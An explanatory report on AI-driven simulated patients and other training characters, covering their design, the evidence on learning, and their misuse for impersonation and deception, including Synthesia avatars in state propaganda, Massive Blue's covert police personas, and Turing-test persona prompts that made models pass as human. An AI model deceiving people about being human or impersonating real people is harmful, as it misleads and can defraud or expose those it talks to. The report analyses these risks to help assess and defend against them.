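# AI-driven simulated humans in training simulators: risks of impersonation, deception and harmful content

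## What simulated humans are and how training simulators use them

A simulated human, or character, is an AI system that plays a person in conversation, by text, by voice or with a moving face. Training simulators use characters so that learners can practise difficult conversations before or alongside real ones. For example, a medical student takes a patient's history, a volunteer answers messages from a teenager in crisis, or a police officer talks to somebody who may turn violent. Nearly all current characters run on a large language model, a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and composes a reply to what the learner types or says.

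### One question, followed through the system

In *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the question "How long have you experienced soreness in your chest?" to show how their simulated patient, AIPatient, answers a medical student. AIPatient takes typed questions. A spoken simulator works in much the same way, but it first converts the student's speech to text and then converts its answer to speech.

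Speech recognition, at the front end of the simulator, turns the student's voice into text, and it fails often enough to be a problem. *MedSimAI* (Hicke, Sewell and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that 410 students at three US medical schools used for 1,024 practice consultations, and lists unstable speech recognition among the things that made it less realistic. Even so, students' top request in the pilot was a way to speak to the patient.

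The text then goes to the language model with a character sheet, which gives written instructions on whom to play, what that person knows and how they behave. In MedSimAI, an instructor fills in a template with the patient's demographics, medical history, communication style and emotional state. Software turns the template into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. These prompts tell the model to avoid medical jargon, describe symptoms as a layperson would and keep the same personality throughout.

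Teachers also asked for control over how much the patient volunteers, which is a large part of designing a simulated patient. In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026) include part of the character sheet for their chatbot, SimPatient. It describes the patient as "medically naïve and reluctant to volunteer information" and instructs the model not to reveal everything at once. If the patient gave the whole history at the first question, the student could not practise drawing it out.

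A sheet can specify how a simulated person speaks as well as what they say. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes a psychotherapy course in which the material for the spoken patients includes an instruction for the voice to break, as if holding back tears. The course team gave a language model the class readings and assignments and had it draft patients to match each week's topic. A teaching assistant revised the drafts. The team then tested each patient in voice conversations of five to ten minutes and adjusted it until the emotion, age and gender came across.

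The character also relies on case facts, which in a simple system are more lines on the sheet. AIPatient keeps them in a separate database that its developers built from 1,500 de-identified hospital records, and it processes each question with six language-model agents, each with a narrow job. For the chest question, the first agent reduces the wording to its intent, "duration of symptom". The second writes a database query, and the third fetches the answer, which is six to eight months. The fourth checks that this answers the question and, if it doesn't, rephrases and tries again. The fifth then rewrites the fact as the patient's reply, in the first person and in keeping with an assigned personality. The last updates a running summary so that the patient does not contradict itself later.

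The full system answered 94.15% of its developers' test questions correctly, against 68.94% for a language model without the fact store and the agents. On questions about family and social history, the scores were 85.56% and 13.33%. *MedEasy* (2026) describes another way to keep a model from making up clinical facts. The case author writes the findings in advance, and the simulator releases each one when the learner takes the action that would reveal it.

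Once the language model has produced a reply, the simulator must give it a voice and perhaps a face. *An AI-Driven Virtual Patient for Breaking Bad News* (2026) describes a patient whose language model tags each line of dialogue with an emotion. For the evaluation, its developers used voice lines generated beforehand with ElevenLabs, a commercial speech generator, because they wanted more natural intonation. Other teams show the patient on a screen as an animated figure. The patient in *An Agentic AI Framework for Training General Practitioner Student Skills* (2025) speaks through a Furhat, a robotic head.

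The last part is the scoring module, usually a second call to a language model that scores the transcript against a marking scheme. MedSimAI can apply the Master Interview Rating Scale, which has 28 items rated from 1 to 5, and the model must support each rating with a quotation from the conversation. The report arrives two or three minutes after the session. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) adds a sensible precaution to a similar scheme. The software deletes any case information that the trainee did not uncover before it passes the case to the scoring model.

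Hicke and colleagues had MedSimAI rescore 104 examination transcripts that trained people had already rated. It matched the human score exactly 32.5% of the time and came within one point 64.1% of the time. It agreed with the human raters on whether a student was weak or adequate 87% of the time. If most of the students were adequate, that last figure overstates how well the system tells the two groups apart, because a scorer that passed everyone would also do well. The developers recommend using the scores for practice feedback, not for grades.

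### What anyone can buy and what the trainer has to write

Most of this chain is not specific to training. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), which describes a spoken university exam rather than a simulated patient, lists what such a system needs and finds that speech recognition, a natural synthetic voice, tolerance for pauses and transcript export are standard features of half a dozen commercial platforms. The language model is also an off-the-shelf product. MedSimAI uses OpenAI's models for both text and voice, and *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars* (2026) describes a therapy simulator that combines an OpenAI model with Microsoft's speech services and an avatar built in Unity, a game engine.

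The parts of a simulator made specifically for training are mainly text: the character sheet, the case facts, the rules for when to release them, and the marking scheme. Some developers also adapt the model, and SimPatient's developers describe their platform as using one tuned on clinical dialogue, but the version in their trial ran on an ordinary small OpenAI model with a careful prompt. A hospital that buys a simulator is therefore buying mostly text, plus the work of fitting rented parts together. This complicates safety because a developer can restrict access to the character sheets and cases, but anyone can still buy access to the voice and model behind them.

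### Scripts and actors

Simulated patients are much older than language models. Early ones were fixed cases on PLATO, a computer teaching system, and later versions added video and branching stories. *GenAI-Supported Virtual Patients in Health Care Education*, a May 2026 systematic review by Jiang, Ye and colleagues, describes the weakness of these scripted patients as predictability, since students can only follow paths that an author has already written.

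In one study from that review, 28 medical students questioned a patient played by GPT-3.5, and the script covered only 60.3% of what they asked. A scripted patient could not have answered the rest, but the language model improvised answers. This improvisation is the reason to use a language model and also the main new hazard, because nobody has checked the answers before a learner hears them, as somebody would have with a script. Small errors occur even when the case material is good. In another study, a simulated diabetes patient presented the essential facts accurately but embellished its answers and gave an inconsistent history of headaches.

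The more demanding comparison is with standardized patients, human actors trained to play the same patient consistently for every learner. Hicke and colleagues cite figures that put them in 79% of US medical schools' practice exams and 91% of the exams that count toward graduation. Actors are expensive to train and schedule, they tire, and their feedback varies, but they are still better than AI patients at some of the things that make a conversation difficult. *Artificial intelligence for affective-domain development in healthcare professions education*, another systematic review, reports complaints from learners and teachers that AI patients have a mechanical tone, reply with delays and offer less scope for building rapport than human actors. Trainee psychologists need practice with clients who are hard to win over, but *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists*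 records the complaint that simulated clients are too simple and agree too readily.

The largest direct comparison had similar results. Tyrrell and colleagues randomized 378 students to practise with an AI patient or with actors. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of the trial, both groups reported better communication skills afterwards, but the AI group did slightly but significantly worse.

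### From a crisis line to clinics and police departments

The best-known early simulator built on machine-learned dialogue is the Crisis Contact Simulator, launched in 2021 by The Trevor Project, a US suicide prevention organization for LGBTQ young people. The organization had about 700 volunteer counsellors answering texts and online chats and wanted ten times as many. Each needed role-play practice with an instructor, but nearly 70% volunteered on nights and weekends, when instructors were hard to find.

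The first character was "Riley", a teenager in North Carolina who feels anxious and depressed and is struggling to come out as genderqueer. According to Google's *How AI helps volunteers support LGBTQ youth in crisis*, the company's charitable arm supplied $2.7 million and nearly 30 staff for the wider collaboration. The team drew on thousands of transcripts of role-plays between trainers and volunteers. Staff then talked to Riley and rated whether it was sensible, specific and authentic, and whether it met the learning objective. The last criterion is easy to overlook, but a character can be convincing without teaching the trainee anything.

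Two of The Trevor Project's decisions still look sound. It used Riley, its artificial teenager, to supplement role-play with human instructors, not to replace it. It also promised that a young person who contacted the service would always reach a human counsellor, so Riley only ever spoke to people who knew it was artificial.

Medicine has since become the main user. More than half of the studies in *Artificial intelligence in undergraduate medical education clinical skills curricula*, a scoping review of work since 2022, concern virtual patients, mostly for low-stakes practice outside scheduled hours. Psychotherapy teachers use simulated characters for topics that are hard to role-play with classmates. The course whose drafting process is described above included simulated patients for sessions on cultural humility, therapist self-disclosure and sexual attraction in therapy. The Unity therapy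 simulator scores each of the trainee's responses during the session on how well it fits acceptance and commitment therapy, the method being taught.

Simulated humans came to police training later. In September 2026 the University of Texas at Arlington (UTA, 2026) said that one of its engineering professors had begun testing a conversational trainer with the Fort Worth Police Department, using real-life scenarios and prompts based on de-escalation principles. The system responds to whether an officer listens and picks up on what the other person wants to talk about. Corning (2026) reported the same month in *Fort Worth police learn de-escalation techniques with AI tool designed at UTA* that officers can use it to rehearse tense encounters before they meet real people.

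### What learners gain

People who use these simulators mostly like them, but it is much less certain that they learn more than they would without them. The published numbers need careful reading.

Jiang and colleagues found 15 studies, with 645 participants, that tested virtual patients built on generative AI in health care education. Fourteen measured what users thought of the patient, seven measured performance, four measured communication skills, and three measured clinical reasoning, with some studies measuring more than one of these. Six had a comparison group. Seven consisted of a single session, and none followed learners over the long term. Thirteen gave no evidence that their measures were valid or reliable. The reviewers conclude that the evidence that these virtual patients are feasible and acceptable is stronger than the evidence that they improve learning, which seems right.

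It may even be generous. The review credits its three randomized trials with significant improvements, but the three tested quite different things:

- In a trial of clinical decision-making with 21 students, both groups practised with an AI patient and only one received automated feedback. The gain belongs to the feedback.
- A trial of history-taking in ophthalmology, with 26 students, did compare an AI patient with a control group that had none. The AI group scored 10.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 4.66 to 16.33).
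- The remaining trial is the AIPatient crossover, which recorded what happened during the consultations and what students thought of them.

In the crossover study, twenty medical students each worked through two cases, once with AIPatient and once with a person playing the same patient. Everyone typed through the same web page, so the students could not see which was which. On five-point scales, they rated AIPatient higher for emotional realism (4.37 to 3.74), freedom from technical problems (4.39 to 3.79) and improving their clinical reasoning (4.41 to 3.97). AIPatient also scored as well or better on a checklist of the information students drew out during the interviews. These results could easily be mistaken for proof that AI patients are better than human ones.

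But the human players were eight or ten volunteers (Yu and colleagues give both numbers) without medical training, and the text interface hid their faces and voices, which are a large part of an actor's performance. Yu and colleagues did not test the students' skills afterwards. The study does show that, in typed conversation, students found the software's emotions more believable than those of a briefed human volunteer, which is encouraging for teachers but less reassuring for anyone concerned about deception.

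In a pilot at the University of Foggia in Italy, Merla (2026) randomized 56 master's students in diagnostic health professions to 20 hours of communication training with either an AI patient or human role-play. The AI patient was a publicly available custom version of ChatGPT that students spoke to in its ordinary voice mode. A week later, the AI group scored 5.74 points higher on a questionnaire about confidence in their own communication (95% confidence interval 3.08 to 8.40), a large effect by the usual conventions. The groups did not differ in how anxious they felt about communicating.

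Merla tested participants only once, after the training, and used an unvalidated Italian translation of the main questionnaire. The 28 participants might well feel more confident without being more competent after hours of talking to a simulated patient that never gets exasperated with them. The pilot's more solid finding is that a course could run on a consumer subscription and a prompt, without a simulator company.

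Studies that used real examinations have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues randomized 50 medical students in the United Kingdom, 22 of whom got access to SimPatient for three months on top of the normal curriculum. Both groups' exam scores rose. The AI group gained 4.42 points more, but the confidence interval, from −13.61 to 22.44, includes both substantial benefit and substantial harm. At one of the MedSimAI schools, the first class with access averaged 88.8 on history-taking, compared with 82.8 for the class before it. At another, 88 students who volunteered to use the system did no better than the 91 who did not. Neither comparison isolates the simulator's effect, because the first is between different year groups and the second is between volunteers and everybody else. Hicke and colleagues suspect that integration with the course made the difference.

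*Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training* suggests that more realistic simulations are not always more useful in counselling training. Doctoral students compared spoken AI patients with video clips to which they recorded a single response. They rated the clips higher for learning from mistakes (4.52 versus 3.20), and their ratings did not differ significantly on any other measure.

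Some of these findings will soon be out of date, because six of the 15 studies in the review built their simulated patients on GPT-3.5, which is several generations old. In one study that tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GPT-3.5 made errors in 12 of 30 simulations and GPT-4 made none. Newer models should simulate patients more consistently, but that alone would not show that students learn more.

### Two risks to keep apart

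A character that is good enough to train on can do harm in two ways, and the remedies have little in common.

A simulated human can harm people outside the training. The operator, meaning whoever runs the character, may use it for impersonation by presenting it as a particular real person (the target) or as the holder of a real role, such as a bank official. This may lead to deception, in which the audience, meaning the people who see, hear or read the character, believes something false, most often that they are dealing with a human being. Deception can also happen without impersonation, as when an invented patient posts in a support group. In either case, the harm depends on people not knowing what they are talking to.

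A simulated human can also harm a learner who knows it is software. A trainee may still be shaken after an hour of talking with Riley about suicide. Some of that distress may be intended, because the scenario's writers chose difficult speech to serve a learning aim, but some may be unintended, as when the model produces a slur or dangerous advice that nobody wrote. The setting also matters, since a learner who expects to be humiliated for mistakes lacks what educators call psychological safety.

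A measure that reduces one of these risks may not reduce the other. Telling people that a character is artificial addresses deception but does very little for a nursing student whom the character has just abused. A filter that blocks slurs will not stop a polite voice that claims to be calling from the bank. Different people are also in a position to act on each risk. An organization that runs a simulator knows who its learners are, can prepare them and can stop a session that goes wrong, but it may never hear about a stranger who has copied one of its character sheets into a rented voice system.

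## Tracing how a training character could be used to deceive

Someone can take one part of a training simulator without the others. A stranger might copy a character sheet but none of the recordings, while a contractor might take the recordings without ever having seen a character sheet. In *Mimetic AI Systems*, Bukingolts (2025) points out that people can also take more from a platform than the speech or video it produces. On some websites, for example, users build a synthetic voice from sample files and then share the voice itself, so anyone who has it can make it say anything instead of only replaying a downloaded clip.

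### Listing what could leave

An assessment of misuse can therefore start with a list of everything in the simulator that would still work somewhere else. For each part, the assessor notes who could take it, whom it could imitate and whom it could mislead. For a simulator with a voice and a face, the answers might look like this:

| Part | Who could take it | Whom it could imitate | Whom it could mislead |
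|---|---|---|---|
| Character sheet and case facts | Course authors, the supplier, a learner who gets the character to repeat its instructions | An invented person, or a real one if the facts came from a real case | People who expect to meet somebody like that, such as members of a patients' group |
| Voice | Customers and staff with access to the voice account | The actor or colleague who recorded it | People who know the speaker, and anyone who takes a natural voice as proof of a human |
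| Face | Customers of the avatar supplier | The actor who lent it, or a profession that the clothes and setting suggest | Viewers who take the presenter for a real doctor, reporter or official |
| Recordings of sessions | Administrators, the supplier, an intruder | The learners | The learners' colleagues, patients and families |
| Scores and marking scheme | Managers, the supplier, an intruder | Nobody | People who later meet a character that somebody tuned with them |

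Paying customers, as well as hackers, could use a training character to deceive people. Customers of the London video company Synthesia, for example, used its avatars in state propaganda.

Recordings of training sessions could be used to imitate the learner, a risk that is easy to overlook. By 2020, according to Bukingolts, text-to-speech models could clone a voice from 15 seconds of audio. One spoken consultation contains far more of the learner's voice than that, and the learner may be a nurse, a police officer or a bank employee, whose voice carries some authority.

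To rank the parts, it also helps to ask what each would give somebody that they could not get elsewhere for about the same money and effort, and who would notice if it were misused. A nurse whose voice is used in a scam may well hear about it, but nobody will complain on behalf of an invented patient.

The answers are judgements on which assessors may disagree, so it helps to record the reasons as well as the ranking. The list also needs reviewing whenever the simulator gains a component. For example, adding speech to a text simulator introduces voices and recordings.

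### Operator, target and audience

Bukingolts describes imitation by AI using three roles: the operator who runs the system, the target it imitates and the audience that perceives the result. One person can fill several roles, and the operator is always part of the audience because they are the first to see the output.

Bukingolts calls an operator's imitation of somebody else contained when only the operator witnesses it. For example, a student working alone might ask a chatbot to explain something in a favourite lecturer's style. The imitation becomes uncontained when the lecturer or anyone else witnesses it. The same distinction applies when people imitate themselves. If a manager has a model draft emails in the manager's own style, the imitation is contained while the emails are drafts and uncontained once the manager sends them.

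The target of an impersonation may be a public figure, a private figure or what Bukingolts calls a proxy figure (a character or group that stands for the people who created it). Somebody who clones a television character's voice imitates the voice actor, and if they also copy the character's words and appearance, they imitate the writers and artists too. Many training characters are proxy figures, because an instructor wrote the character sheet, an actor may have supplied the voice, and the medical history may come from real patients, as AIPatient's did.

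The framework needs two additions to fit a simulator well. First, an assessor should record what each audience believes as well as who is in it. The framework defines containment by who witnesses an imitation, regardless of what they believe. Under that definition, a character that a nursing school runs for its students is uncontained because other people see it, even though nobody in the room is fooled.

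The other difficulty is that Bukingolts requires a target who can ultimately be traced to one or more nameable people. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition. It uses "AI automatons" to mean AI systems intended to imitate humans, and the target can be an individual, a group, an invented persona or a generic human. This definition suits training characters better, since many of them imitate a kind of person rather than anyone in particular.

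Olteanu and colleagues also separate interactors, who talk to a simulation, from spectators, who only observe it. The distinction matters for training simulators because they are built for interactors. Both groups can come away with a false belief, but an interactor can also be drawn into giving away something such as a medical history or money.

### One patient in three settings

In a hypothetical example, a nursing school creates a simulated patient, Denise Hallam, for a course on giving bad news. She is 54 and has just learned that her breast cancer has spread. Her character sheet describes her as frightened, short of money and slow to admit either, and her synthetic voice is modelled on an actor's.

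In class, the school is the operator. The actor is the only target, because Denise imitates the actor's voice and nothing else about any real person. The audience is students who know that she is software, so nobody believes anything false. This is true only while Denise stays in the course. A student who plays a clip to a friend without explaining it changes both the audience and what the audience believes.

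Suppose somebody copies Denise's sheet and voice and runs her in an online group for people with cancer. The character is the same, but she has a new operator and an audience that takes her for a fellow patient. Her reluctance to talk about money, which was meant to teach students to ask gently, now makes her more believable when the subject comes up. Members may give her sympathy, details of their own illnesses or cash.

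The operator in that case has not impersonated any particular person, but the members are still deceived. They believe that Denise exists, that her experiences happened, and that a human being is writing to them. A rule that only forbids copying real people would not cover the leaked Denise character.

The operator might instead give Denise the name and history of a real patient, and a voice cloned from recordings of that patient. The target is then a private figure, and the audience might be her sister or her clinic. If the operator plays the imitation to the patient herself, perhaps to intimidate her, she is both target and audience. More people can be hurt than in the support group, since the patient may lose her privacy and reputation and her sister may lose money. But the patient can also say that it wasn't her. A rule requiring consent to use a person's voice or identity addresses this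 case directly.

In real cases, a character can be partly invented and partly based on real people. Olteanu and colleagues mention "Grandpa Brian", a Meta social media account that presented itself as an African-American retired entrepreneur, with a fictional biography that was supposedly a composite of real elders' lives. In *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (The Star, 2025), a report by the news agency AFP, the South Korean actor Simon Lee describes finding his licensed likeness on TikTok and Instagram, sometimes as a gynaecologist or a surgeon, recommending lemon balm tea for weight loss. The surgeon was invented but had Lee's face and a real profession. Viewers could be misled without recognizing Lee, because the recommendation relied on a surgeon's authority.

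### Synthesia's avatars in state propaganda

The closest documented case to a misused training character involves Synthesia, a company that makes avatar videos. Garfinkle (2025), in *AI avatars are here in full force*, reports that customers most often use Synthesia for business training and internal communications. The customer picks a face and a language and types a script, and the software produces a video of the avatar reading it. Because the videos in this case were prerecorded, the avatars could not hear or answer viewers, so the case is evidence about how faces and voices get misused but not about live conversation.

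#### What the actors agreed to

Synthesia based its stock avatars, which any customer could choose, on paid actors. One was Dan Dewhirst, a British actor who signed a contract in 2021, when the pandemic had stopped most acting work. Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face* reports that he worried about how much the contract allowed and took it to his agent, his union and lawyers. Synthesia assured him that nobody would use his avatar for anything illegal or unsavoury. The Star reports that Connor Yeates, another British actor, signed a three-year contract for €4,600 while he was sleeping on a friend's sofa.

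Olteanu and colleagues distinguish control over whether a person is simulated from control over what the simulation is used for. When the actors signed, they had control over whether they were simulated. They relied on the company's screening of its customers to control what the simulations were used for, and that screening failed.

#### What customers made

In late 2022 the research company Graphika found that Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese propaganda network it had been exposing since 2019, had begun using news anchors. They appeared in two short videos from a channel called Wolf News. One video attacked the US government over gun violence, and the other stressed the importance of US-China cooperation to the world economy. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* reports that its analysts at first took the anchors for hired actors.

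Reverse image searches turned up the same two faces in unrelated advertisements. In one, for a freight broker, the man introduced himself as an avatar. The analysts then found both presenters in Synthesia's catalogue under the names Anna and Jason. The searches worked because so many customers had used these stock faces. A search would not have found such matches for a face made for a single customer or for a text-only character.

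The Wolf News videos were not very effective. Their scripts were full of grammatical errors, and none had more than 300 views. Graphika concluded that the propagandists mainly saved time and money, since Synthesia could produce a video in minutes on a subscription that started at $30 a month.

Other customers followed quickly. In January 2023, videos appeared in which avatars supported Burkina Faso's military government. Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) describes one avatar, "Alicia", who called herself a pan-Africanist and appealed for African solidarity in an American accent. Yeates's likeness was also used to promote Ibrahim Traoré, the country's leader.

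The Venezuelan videos had far better distribution. An English-speaking avatar on a fictitious channel, House of News en Español, asked whether the media had exaggerated the country's poverty, and Venezuelan state television showed the video as if it came from a genuine US news channel. The avatar's mouth and speech were slightly out of step, but that hardly mattered when a national broadcaster was vouching for the video. This suggests that an assessor should give distribution at least as much weight as realism. Far Out quotes Dewhirst as saying "I'm literally the face of fake news" after somebody eventually sent him a fake news report anchored by his own avatar.

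#### How Synthesia responded

Synthesia already had rules against this. When Graphika looked at its website, the company promised to screen all content internally before release and said it did not tolerate political content. Victor Riparbelli, the chief executive, said the Wolf News videos broke the terms of service and called on policymakers to set rules. But when he was shown one of the videos, he also said, according to Semafor, "It's very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation."

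He was right, though his point may be more awkward for Synthesia than he intended. The view that the world economy needs China and the United States to cooperate is a respectable one. The false parts were the journalist and the news channel, and a moderator who checks only the script will miss both. Alexandru Voica, the company's head of corporate affairs, later told AFP that a few videos had got through partly because of an enforcement gap for "factually accurate but polarising type content", according to The Star.

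Synthesia banned the account behind the Burkina Faso videos but did not disclose whose it was, and the AI Incident Database (2025), a public catalogue of harms from AI, still lists their source as unidentified. Synthesia also banned the Venezuelan customer. These bans stop the same account from making more videos but don't remove copies already circulating.

Synthesia then restricted the use of its stock avatars. *Introducing new guidelines for political content on Synthesia* (Voica, 2024) limits political videos to verified enterprise customers who use an avatar of their own. Under a similar rule for news, stock avatars may not report current events, but they may explain how journalism works, and enterprise customers may use them for internal announcements. This is a sensible response to Wolf News because it addresses who appears to be speaking as well as what is said.

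Synthesia gave actors some new protections and a chance of better pay. Voica (2025), in *Synthesia launches talent experience program*, said that customers could not use stock avatars in paid social media advertising and that broadcast use needed a separate release. Synthesia would delete the avatar of any actor who opted out. Selected actors would also share a $1 million pool of company stock, but the ordinary arrangement remained a flat fee for three years.

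Since May 2025 Synthesia has also published yearly figures on moderation. According to The Next Web's *Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026), its automated checks reviewed more than 11.5 million pieces of content in 2025 and removed 841,957, or about 7%. Users filed 12,450 appeals, and the company reversed its decision in about 31% of them, which shows that its moderation sometimes blocks legitimate work. The figures don't measure how much harmful material got through, which outsiders would most like to know.

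The Belgian public broadcaster RTBF ran a more informative outside test, trying to make non-consensual deepfakes, political propaganda, racist content and investment scams with several AI video tools. Synthesia blocked all four categories, while several competitors generated all of them. One journalistic test can't establish how well Synthesia's system would resist a patient adversary, but the result is a marked improvement on 2022.

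The rules have since loosened in some respects. Voica (2026), in *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0*, describes more relaxed rules for custom avatars, which customers base on themselves or design with AI. Voica also promises consistent moderation standards across all avatar types, so it is unclear exactly what has been relaxed. Synthesia has been trying to reduce false alarms, and customers can now edit and resubmit a rejected video that they might previously have lost. This is fairer to customers who made an honest mistake, but it also gives dishonest customers more attempts.

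Synthesia's AI-designed faces come from other companies' image models, and it now relies partly on those suppliers to block non-consensual likenesses. Synthesia (2026) therefore describes responsibility as shared between itself, its customers and the model developers. Buyers will want to know which of the three handles complaints.

#### From presenters to conversation

In July 2026 Synthesia began selling an interactive trainer, at first to enterprise customers. *Introducing Roleplay Sessions* describes avatars that hold a live conversation, with scenarios and personas that the customer defines and a score for each skill. Synthesia later extended the trainer to every plan, including the free one, according to *Start free, scale when you're ready*.

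Synthesia, which supplied the Wolf News anchors, now supplies avatars that can hold live conversations. Its main safeguard has been to check scripts before generating video, but a live conversation has no finished script to check. Synthesia would need to moderate replies as the avatar produces them. The launch announcement covers security certification and data protection but does not explain how the company would do this.

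### Personas sold for undercover work

Massive Blue, a New York company, sells police departments a product called Overwatch that is much closer to a live training character. Its AI-generated personas talk to people by text message and on social media and collect intelligence on them. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* draws on contracts and internal documents obtained through public records requests. It reports that police departments near the US border with Mexico were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for Overwatch. The people the personas were meant to contact included suspected drug and human traffickers, but also "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists. By the summer before the article appeared, Overwatch had not led to any known arrests.

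Like a training character, an Overwatch persona combines an invented person, a believable way of talking and a purpose for the conversation. Those elements would fit in the de-escalation trainer that Fort Worth police have been testing. An officer using that trainer knows the character is software, while an Overwatch persona is useful only if the person talking to it doesn't know that.

Massive Blue sold Overwatch for covert work from the start, so it is not an example of a repurposed trainer. But it does show that some customers, including public authorities, will pay for characters that strangers take for human. An assessor considering who could use a training character to deceive should therefore include the organization that bought the simulator. For example, a police department that trains with a convincing simulated trafficker might well consider using the character in covert work.

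None of these cases involves an interactive training simulator being used against outsiders. The Synthesia videos were not interactive, and Overwatch was never a training tool. So few cases do not show that such repurposing has never happened, and it would be hard to recognize. Graphika could trace Anna and Jason through their faces, but a copied character sheet produces ordinary typed messages that don't identify the course it came from.

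### Whether a simulator adds to what chatbots can do

A developer might object that this caution is misplaced because public chatbots can already play a frightened patient or an angry customer, so someone with bad intentions doesn't need to steal a training character from a nursing school.

A good deal of evidence supports the developer's side. Merla's course in Foggia needed only a public version of ChatGPT. RTBF found several video tools that would make what Synthesia refused to, and an AFP journalist got an avatar on another platform to say outrageous things. Graphika expects propagandists to keep using the most readily available tools, which will seldom be tools that require a hospital login. Bukingolts notes that operators who meet restrictions on one platform can move to another with fewer.

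The objection mostly holds for the written character. Training teams add testing, as the teams behind Riley and the spoken psychotherapy patients both did before learners met the characters. Someone who steals a tested character avoids that work and gets one that is less likely to contradict itself. But a language model wrote the first drafts for the psychotherapy course, and anyone else can also have a model draft a character and then test it on strangers.

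Saving effort can still matter to someone who could have made the material themselves. Graphika thought the Wolf News operators gained mainly speed and low cost. They could have hired actors instead, as Graphika had seen an unconnected operation in Pakistan do in 2021. A library of several hundred tested characters might similarly attract someone who wanted many at once, though a single character sheet probably would not.

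A training simulator may contain the voice of a real private person, such as a ward sister whom a hospital recorded for it, while a public chatbot comes with only a few stock voices. The simulator adds nothing for someone impersonating a politician or celebrity, because hours of their speech are already online. For a private person, though, it may hold the only clean recording that an outsider could get. The same is true of learners' recordings, which are also labelled with the learner's name and employer.

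A training archive pairs thousands of conversations with scores, and a high score often means that the learner won somebody's trust or got a reluctant person to talk. A developer could use the learners' side of these conversations to tune a system that is good at drawing people out, whether those people are patients or victims.

How much that would help depends on what the scores measure. Many of them come from another language model, which often disagrees with human raters about the exact score, as with MedSimAI. They also record what worked on a simulated person, which may not work on a real one. General chatbot companies also have far more conversations to learn from. The scores would help more if a company connected them to results outside the simulator. Synthesia advertises a dashboard that shows managers which skills correlate with real performance, and sales is one of the uses it was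 launched for. If performance there means closing deals, the data show what works on real customers, and no public chatbot comes with such data.

This risk is still hypothetical. This section documents no case of anyone training a deceptive system on a simulator's scores, and how often a character actually fools people needs to be measured. Even so, the argument suggests that recordings and voices of identifiable people need the most protection, followed by scores that somebody has linked to real outcomes. Restricting access to character sheets while leaving session recordings on a shared drive would get these priorities backwards, because character sheets are the easiest part for a stranger to replace.

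## Estimating how convincing the deception would be

A character can be convincing in several ways, and a test of one reveals little about the others. With the copied Denise Hallam, members of the cancer group might believe she is human, and a real patient's sister might believe she is the patient. People might also come to trust Denise, and somebody might do what she asks, such as sending money. But a member might never doubt that Denise is human and still not trust her, or might trust her completely and still not send anything.

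*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI copies of people, distinguishes general human-likeness from likeness to a particular person. It also treats a test result as a fact about the system, the judge and the procedure together. This is a good approach for assessors, because a result such as "judged human 73% of the time" means little unless they know who the judges were, how long they talked and what they knew beforehand.

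### Passing as human in typed conversation

The best evidence concerns typed conversation between strangers. In a three-party Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a program at the same time and then picks which one is the person. A judge who cannot tell them apart will pick the program about half the time. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute games. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23%, so they were not just guessing.

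GPT-4.5 did this well only when the prompt gave it a persona. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the persona as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. When the prompt said only that the model was taking part in a Turing test, its share fell to 36%. The judges mostly made small talk, and they took typing mistakes, gaps in knowledge and direct, informal answers as signs of a human. Chatbots produce few of these by default. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are not so good at working out what that would take, which the persona prompt spelled out for them.

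A character sheet serves much the same purpose. SimPatient's reticent patient, who knows little about medicine, is also the kind of person these judges found convincing.

If the judges had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from the humans, the figure would have been 50%, not 73%. Brunet measures a judge's ability to discriminate as |2 × accuracy − 1|, so judges who are right 27% of the time score 0.46, the same as judges who are right 73% of the time. The judges therefore did detect a difference between GPT-4.5 and the humans, but they mistook which was which, and that mistake is what matters when estimating deception.

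Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with a 15-minute limit and 205 new participants. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa-3.1, an older open model, in 56%. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, therefore counts at least three models as having passed. The 73% and 59% figures come from different models, so the drop does not show that the extra ten minutes helped judges.

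#### The test in Finnish

All of these games were in English with participants in the United States, and a researcher had written the persona. Segersven and Henttonen (2026) changed both in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because its training data would contain much less Finnish text and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from formal Finnish. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the game that human players received and had it write its own role prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

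Thirty-six people finished the game, which had no time limit. In their final judgements, 17 identified the human, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen subtract wrong answers from right ones and divide by the total, which gives 1/36, or 0.03. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect identification. The spread of scores they report implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.36. At the top of that range, judges would be right about two times in three. The study is too small to rule out that Finns can spot the model more often than chance, but it makes reliable detection very unlikely.

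Judges who relied on wording, grammar or slang did worst. They scored −0.35 across 58 exchanges, so they were wrong more often than right. The most common mistake was to treat colloquial Finnish as proof of a human. Judges scored 0.29 when they probed the known weaknesses of language models, although they did so in only 24 exchanges.

The Finnish result supports the earlier judgement that a character sheet is easy to replace. The sheet greatly affects whether a model passes as human, but an operator without one can have the model write it.

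#### Simulated patients

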